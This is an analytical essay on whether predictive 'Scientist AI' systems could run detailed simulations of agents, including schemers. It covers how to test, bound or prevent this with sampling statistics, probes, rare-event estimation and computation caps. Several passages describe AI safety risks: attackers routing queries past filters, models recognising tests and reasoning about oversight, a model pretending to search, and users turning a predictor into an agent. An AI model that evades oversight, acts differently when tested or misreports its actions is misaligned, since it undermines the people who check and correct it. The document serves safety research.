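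This calculation shows that a random draw would almost never produce an agentic predictor, but training doesn't draw at random. Strong Go players are just as rare among randomly drawn players, yet training produced AlphaGo. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare, and training is supposed to find them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that training doesn't favour agentic predictors over other equally accurate ones. Bengio expects this because the training signal would never depend on the real or anticipated effects of the system's predictions.

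The 2026 safety case turns the argument into a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with about the same training loss. C limits how many times larger training can make that share. If R were 10⁻²⁰⁰, a C of 10¹⁹⁰ would keep the probability at or below 10⁻¹⁰, but with a C of 10²⁰⁰ the bound would guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous predictors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice, and that they have not formally shown that R is small in specific scenarios.

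One example from Bengio and colleagues is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that severely harming 100 users would require the predictor to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If it had an independent 1% chance of making each of these 10,000 mistakes, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this figure only to convey the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

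The probability would be much higher, though still tiny, if a single faulty component caused all the mistakes. The chance of guessing a particular 1,000-bit component is about 10⁻³⁰¹, compared with 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A predictor that has learned to simulate schemers in detail might already have most of that component for legitimate reasons, so fewer bits would have to arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider predictors that give too much weight to a hidden malicious agent as an explanation of the data. They argue that training would penalise the resulting errors and would not favour them.

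### Being an agent and representing one

"The system is not an agent" and "its theories represent no agent in detail" are separate claims. A biography is not an agent, even if it describes a schemer's reasoning in detail, and a robot vacuum cleaner can pursue a goal without representing any agent. Refinement on demand directly affects only the second claim. When Scientist AI simulates Alice reading her letter, it gains a more detailed model of her but no preference about whether she resigns.

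One of the 2025 arguments counts against detailed agents only when they don't help to explain the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and that ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data are considered. Detailed models of people can overcome this penalty because real people do help to explain the data. Suppose a fuller account of how people deliberate takes 1,000 extra bits, but makes the recorded behaviour of millions of people 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times more probable. The fuller account is then 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than the simpler one.

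A detailed representation of an agent can still produce some of the effects people fear from agents. If someone asks what a skilled fraudster would write to Alice, an accurate answer is a persuasive fraudulent letter, even though the predictor does not have the goal of defrauding her. Scientist AI outputs probabilities, not letters, which makes this harder, but a user could generate many letters elsewhere and ask which one the fraudster would most likely send. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers.

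### Simulated people

The moral status of simulated people depends mostly on what a model runs. A file on a disk isn't thinking, and a person nobody has simulated yet has had no experiences. A stored simulation paused halfway through might be an exception, if deleting it would end a life.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried that an AI trying to predict humans might build models so detailed that they were themselves people, and then discard them as it moved on to other hypotheses. He proposed a test that must return 1 for every computation that is a person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the computation is not a person. A designer could use several such tests, since a 0 from any one of them would be enough.

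A predictor that refines on demand could apply these tests each time before adding detail. A model that records only Alice's platform would pass immediately, so most queries would take little checking. It is difficult to write a test that can clear a detailed simulation. A cautious test might return 1 for anything with memory and deliberation, but the predictor would then have to answer the letter question with a coarse model.

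The claim about typical queries is too weak for this purpose. The service that runs a million detailed agents a day uses them on only one query in a thousand, so a typical query runs none. Yet if each simulation covers ten seconds of thought, the service produces about 116 days of simulated thought every day.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on detail being filled in as needed in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He argues that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become capable of simulating their ancestors, almost none of those that do are interested in running many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. To show that such simulations are feasible, he estimates that simulating all the human minds in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. The rest of the world could need much less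 computation than a full physical simulation, because the simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in small-scale detail when someone was about to look through a microscope.

In that scenario the simulator runs the minds in full and saves computation on their surroundings, whereas a predictor with coarse agent models saves computation on the minds. Bostrom also considers simulations in which only a few people are fully simulated and the rest are "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the full ones notice nothing suspicious. He says it is unclear how much less computation shadow-people would take, and not obvious that something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

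A coarse model of Alice needs much less detail than a shadow-person because it only has to answer a query. But to answer the query about the letter, the predictor may simulate her for a few seconds, with memories it has just invented to fit her records. If such a simulation can have experiences, the simulated Alice might remember a colleague's dismissal that was never itself simulated. It isn't obvious that her dread would matter less because the memory was new, although stopping the simulation would cut short a few seconds of experience rather than decades.

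Whether she would feel anything depends on what consciousness requires. Someone who thinks it requires neuron-like activity could accept that the predictor reproduces Alice's reasoning and still deny that she feels dread. The Explainer's short chain of statements also seems less likely to involve experience than a simulation with working memory and attention, even if both give the same forecast.

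### Detailed models that stay idle

If only running matters, a detailed model that stays idle should make no difference to what a system experiences. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that this is hard to reconcile with the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. Otherwise, replaying a recording of the program's steps would count as running it.
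2. Take a program that is supposed to produce consciousness on a certain input. Maudlin describes a machine called Olympia that goes through the corresponding states for that input in a simple, fixed sequence. Olympia can't respond to any other input, so it isn't running the program.
3. Now connect backup machinery that would take over if the input were different. The combined machine would respond correctly to every input, so it is running the program.
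4. On the original input the backup machinery never does anything. Connecting it therefore leaves the activity unchanged, but is supposed to make the difference between no experience and experience.

Maudlin holds that experience at a given time depends on physical activity at that time, so he rejects the view that running a program is enough for experience. His argument matters here because a predictor that adds detail on demand often has idle machinery. Suppose two predictors do exactly the same thing when they answer the platform question, but only one could have simulated Alice's deliberation. If idle machinery can affect experience, the two might differ morally, and the simulations a predictor could run would matter as well as the ones it does run.

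Colin Klein replies in *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008) that a computation depends on the dispositions of the material that carries it out, meaning how the material would react to changes. A system can then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, so it doesn't need the extra machinery. On this account, simulating Alice as she reads her letter is a genuine computation while it lasts, and an unused simulator adds nothing to the platform query. A defender of computational theories could instead accept that idle structure matters, but would have to explain how parts that do nothing can change what someone feels.

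### Queries that an adversary can reach

Safety depends more on availability, because someone other than the designers may choose the queries. An attacker can repeatedly send a query that almost never occurs in ordinary use. The relevant queries are therefore all those that can reach the model, including those that get past a filter and those that other software sends. If someone steals the parameters, the operators' rules no longer limit which queries can reach the model.

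One proposed use of Scientist AI is to check other AI systems' actions before they are taken. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes deploying a software patch. If the agent also writes the patch, it chooses part of the query that the predictor receives. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking such a predictor whether running a piece of source code would create a security risk. If the code is itself an AI agent, working out what it will do may require simulating it step by step. The query then supplies nearly all the detail, so the model's share is close to zero, but the detailed agent still runs inside the system meant to provide protection. The 2026 safety theorem doesn't cover adversarial queries, so it doesn't settle this case.

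Knowing how much of the agent comes from the model still helps in choosing a defence. A filter can at least inspect an agent supplied in the query before the predictor runs anything, but if the model supplies the agent, the query may be a short question with nothing suspicious in it.

Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions might be enough to prevent misuse of a public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction would also make detailed agents less available, but not unavailable, because a question can depend on someone's thinking without mentioning her. "Will the desk by the window be empty on Monday?" is a factual question about a desk, but the answer may depend on how Alice reads her letter. Forecasts of train crowding and share prices also depend on people's decisions. Blocking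 every such question would rule out much of what people want a predictor for, including many questions about whether an action would harm someone.

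## How the absence of detailed agents could be tested or enforced

One counterexample refutes the claim that a model runs no detailed agents on any permitted query. Testing can prove this claim only if there are few enough permitted queries to try them all. It can also support weaker claims about a particular query or about typical queries. Designers can try to secure the stronger claim by restricting what the model can compute.

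### Sampling and the rule of three

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 queries independently from ordinary use, can tell whenever the model refines as far as a detailed agent, and finds no cases. If the model does this on a share p of such queries, the probability of finding none in n queries is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a model runs a detailed agent on a fraction p of queries, the probability of finding no cases in n independent queries falls to 5% when np is about 3. By the statisticians' rule of three, if n independent trials produce no cases, the rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 10,000 queries the bound is 0.03%, so a service that answers a billion queries a day could still run about 300,000 detailed agents daily. If the tester's method detects only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

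In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "Zero is not a rate". They trained a language model to write a more secure piece of code. Samples of 2,000 runs from the original model and from the retrained one typically contained no insecure choices, so samples of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped.

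The sample also has to resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Even this method usually misses very rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

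Models can also recognise hand-written tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In alignment evaluations, the model under test reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use. A predictor that reasoned about oversight might be modelling its testers, so a hand-written test could cause refinement that ordinary queries would not.

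### When real queries are harder than test queries

The rule of three applies only to queries like the ones in the sample. Suppose all 10,000 test queries ask where commuters will be on ordinary mornings, and the model refines on none of them. After release, 5% of queries are as hard as the one about Alice's letter, and the model refines on all of them. It then runs 500,000 detailed agents in ten million queries, more than 160 times the maximum implied by the bound.

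This mismatch is likely, because refinement happens where prediction is hard. People have little reason to ask a predictor which platform Alice uses, and they will probably ask harder questions as predictors improve. Attackers may also search for unusual queries.

The measured rate of a behavior depends on both the model and the population of queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write extremely long responses to randomly generated prompts. GPT-OSS-20B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 30.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 1.8% of those built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Across the models tested, changing the source of the prompts changed the estimated rate by up to a factor of about 100.

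The mismatch can be small when use is stable. Most of the largest errors Williams and colleagues found came from differences between their simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. But they compared successive versions of similar chatbots, and warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

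### What a probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each number in part of a network's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights and the constant so that the score is high when some property is present and low when it is absent. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained a separate probe on each attention head of a model that answers questions about videos, and the probes on many of the heads accurately identified what a character believed. To check whether a network uses this information, researchers can push its activations in the direction the probe found. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that doing this changed the answers of two small models, even on tasks that were not used to train the probe.

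Suppose a tester has a probe that detects when a model is representing Alice's memory of her colleague's dismissal. If the model adds detail only on demand, even a perfect probe will find nothing when the model answers the platform question. That result supports the claim that the detail is absent for that query, but it is almost no evidence about the letter. Repeating the test on thousands of routine queries adds evidence only about routine queries.

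To train the probe, the tester also needs some examples in which this model is known to run a detailed agent, but any such example already refutes the claim that the model never runs one. Probes are therefore better suited to measuring how often a model adds detail to its models of agents than to showing that it can't.

A probe trained on familiar queries may also fail on unfamiliar ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct became less accurate on new kinds of data, especially data with longer answers. Probes trained on the new data still worked, so the information was still there, but its relationship to the activations had changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly found that probes performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. This is a particular concern here because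 simulating someone's deliberation is likely to involve long text.

Probes can raise false alarms too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on new prompts. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe for detailed agents might likewise raise a false alarm on any emotional letter. Probes seem to be more reliable when the test inputs change less. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for a model's mistakes still predicted them better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed.

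### Choosing queries by their triggers

Research on chess shows how to choose better test cases. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network in the chess program Leela considers future moves. Leela normally combines the network with a separate search, but they studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network couldn't, which simple rules of thumb probably couldn't handle either.

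In these puzzles, the square where Leela's second move would land was unusually important. When Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for that square with those from a slightly altered position, the average effect was large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. A simple probe also identified the second move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the look-ahead varied greatly between positions, so a test on ordinary positions might have missed it.

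A tester could compare the full predictor with a weaker network that models agents only coarsely. She would keep the queries about people that the full predictor answers well and the coarse model answers badly, since something beyond the coarse model must be producing the good answers. That something could be a detailed simulation or an amortised mapping, so she would look for intermediate steps of thinking inside the full predictor and test whether replacing them changed the forecast.

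The known triggers suggest where to find such queries. One group would involve divergent beliefs. For example, Alice might work out from an empty platform and a half-heard announcement that her train has moved. (A simple false belief isn't enough, because a coarse model of Alice that includes her beliefs can handle it.) A second group would present novel dilemmas, such as an offer to let Alice keep her job if she dismisses the colleague who trained her. A habit or an amortised mapping would be less likely to work here, because past cases would offer little help. A third group would raise the stakes by adding that someone will act on the answer. Each query needs a closely matched version without the trigger, so that the tester can attribute any difference to the trigger.

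Testing hard and routine queries separately also gives a more useful bound. Suppose the tester finds no refinement in 10,000 routine queries or in 3,000 hard ones. The rule of three gives bounds of 0.03% and 0.1%. If 5% of real queries are hard, the overall bound is

0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 0.1% ≈ 0.034%

If the share of hard queries later rises to half, she can recalculate the bound as 0.065% without running new tests. Each separate bound has 95% confidence, so she can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The calculation still assumes that future hard queries resemble the ones she tested.

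### Estimating rates too low to observe

To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, a tester who samples at random needs about ten million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced this number by using the fact that failures cluster. On one template for maths problems, about 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program samples some problems, records which values led to errors, samples those values more often, and repeats. It then corrects for the uneven sampling. If it tests 2/7 ten times as often as random sampling would, it counts each error on 2/7 as a tenth of an error. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs.

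The program samples evenly until it finds a failure, because it has nothing to guide its search before then. It can therefore help a tester measure how often a model runs detailed agents once she has found a few cases, but it adds little before then.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get information even from queries on which nothing went wrong. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the behaviour. They then fit a line to the queries with the highest values, using the rule that

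−log(−log p)

rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability among 100 queries is 1 in 10⁶, and among 1,000 queries it is 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The highest probability should be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same population, so it corrects for the number of queries but not for their difficulty.

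Reichherzer and colleagues instead make the behaviour more common, measure it, and extrapolate back. Their method requires a model from before some safety training and one from after it. At each token, it calculates

log p_α = log p_before + α · (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and higher values exaggerate what the training removed. In their example of insecure code, 124 of 1,024 runs failed with α at 4.5. From the token probabilities in those failures, they worked out how fast the rate changes with α and followed the trend back to the trained model. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method reached rates of about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled runs. It measures how often a given prompt leads to the behaviour, so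 it could estimate how often the letter query still leads to a written simulation after training against them, but it can't find other queries that do.

Searching for rare inputs can also give false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimation methods on small networks, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An alternative that recombined the networks' activations tended to overestimate the probabilities. A safety auditor might prefer an overestimate, since an estimate of zero could hide the cases she is worried about.

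All these methods need a way to detect detailed simulations of agents. A grader can read a written simulation, but finding one inside a network's layers requires probes and replacement tests, which sometimes give wrong results. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of queries, and only 0.01% involve such a simulation, about ten of every eleven flags will be false.

### Measuring effort

A tester who can count the computation a model uses can look for refinement without access to its activations. A model that refines on demand should write more reasoning about Alice's letter when her contract continues than when it ends on Friday. A large difference between such matched queries would justify a closer look, but models also compute more for reasons unrelated to people. Eshra and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, passed 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of their random prompts,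 which probably contained nobody to simulate. In nearly every response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the budget and the model returned no visible answer.

This method can estimate how often effort becomes extreme. It runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest responses, generates variations on them, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the cutoffs for the longest 10% were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens in successive rounds, and about a third of the last group passed 20,000. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 runs, whereas random sampling would need about 30,000 to find ten cases.

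Using the same amount of computation on every question is weak evidence that a model isn't adding detail to its agents. Leela's chess network performs the same number of operations on every position, so counting them would not have revealed that it looks ahead in some. Low computation on common letters may correctly show that a model has amortised them, but it is little evidence of how the model handles unusual letters that the test doesn't include. A system could also simulate Alice in advance, save the result, and look it up when someone asks.

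If a detailed simulation of Alice needs at least K operations, a query that uses fewer than K can't run one. But K is hard to determine, and a simulation that includes only a phrase, a memory and a decision might need very little computation.

### Caps, records and refusal

Instead of testing for detailed agents, designers could try to prevent them. In the earlier example, 5% of queries are hard, and the coarse model loses 1 bit on each hard query and 0.01 bits on each routine one. A system that adds detail on every hard query avoids the 1-bit loss, so it loses an average of 0.0095 bits per query, not counting computation. This average is a baseline for measuring how much each design loses.

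One option is to cap the computation the system may use for each agent. A cap that rules out all detailed runs raises the average loss by 0.05 bits per query, to 0.0595 bits, and all of the increase comes from hard queries. A looser cap that allowed a shortened simulation, and recovered 60% of the gain from detailed runs, would raise the average loss by only 0.02 bits.

A strict cap on the computation used to model each agent can support the claim that no permitted query produces a detailed agent, because the cap applies regardless of which queries trigger refinement. But enforcing it requires identifying which computation belongs to which agent. A dense network doesn't separate the computation for one agent, Alice, from the rest, so in practice designers can only limit computation per query. Even if each agent's computation is tracked separately, a system might divide Alice into several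 smaller "agents", one for her memory and one for her attention, and keep each under the cap.

Designers could also build an explicit world model that records the resolution it uses for each agent. The entry for Alice might show that the system modelled her goal and her own beliefs, and list any memories it invented. Fornasiere and colleagues propose something similar for Scientist AI, whose predictions would have to pass through a causal model that people can inspect. Keeping records does not itself reduce accuracy, although writing everything explicitly might. If that lost another 0.01 bits on every query, the loss would be a fifth of that from the strict cap.

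Complete records would let a tester count detailed agents instead of estimating their rate from a sample, but they would not prevent the system from running one on the next query. The records might also be incomplete, because a network that supplies probabilities to the explicit model might simulate Alice internally. An auditor could check for this by recomputing forecasts from the recorded models alone. If those models are all coarse and would lose 1 bit on hard queries, but the system loses only 0.1 bits, something outside the records is improving its answers, perhaps an unrecorded simulation or an amortised mapping.

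The remaining option is to have only coarse models and decline any query they can't answer well. With a perfect trigger, the system declines 5% of queries and answers the rest as accurately as the baseline does. With the trigger that misses 20% of hard queries and fires on 10% of routine ones, it declines 13.5% of queries, most of which it could have answered well, and answers another 1% badly. A poor trigger makes this system less useful but doesn't cause it to run detailed agents.

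| Design | Accuracy or answers given up | Strongest claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Cap that blocks all detailed runs | 0.05 bits per query on average | Every permitted query |
| Resolution records | None, if the explicit model is as accurate | Each recorded query |
| Refusal with a perfect trigger | Answers to 5% of queries | Every permitted query |
| Refusal with the imperfect trigger | Answers to 13.5% of queries, and 1 bit on another 1% | Every permitted query |

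Refusal is a weaker safeguard when it relies on a filter in front of a model that can still refine. If the filter misses 20% of hard queries, 1% of all queries get through and cause refinement, producing 100,000 detailed agents in ten million queries. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that another copy of Scientist AI could act as the filter by estimating how likely an answer is to cause harm. That copy would have to predict what people would do with the answer, so it might need to model them in detail itself.

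### Whether a cap removes detail or compresses it

Caps might fail because training could teach a network to compress the useful parts of a simulation until they fit. Leela's chess network shows that this is possible. It has only 15 layers and uses no external search, yet Jenner and colleagues found that it represents future moves, and Cruz found evidence that it contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead. A cap on written reasoning could similarly push a simulation of Alice into a network's layers, where a tester would have to find it with probes instead of reading it.

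A network that compresses its simulation of an agent still has to leave things out. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another, so the network might simulate the agent recalling one memory and making a decision, but not reflecting for an hour. This limit could be enough to reduce both the risk of a scheming simulation and the amount of simulated experience. The network might also have amortised the problem by learning to predict the answer directly, in which case it runs no detailed agent.

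The reply justifies using caps to limit detail, but the objection is still a reason not to treat a cap as proof that detail is absent. To check, a tester could repeat the memory-replacement test on the capped network, using letters chosen to require deliberation. If changing the memory still changes the forecast as it would change Alice's decision, the cap has made the simulation shorter and harder to read but has not removed it.
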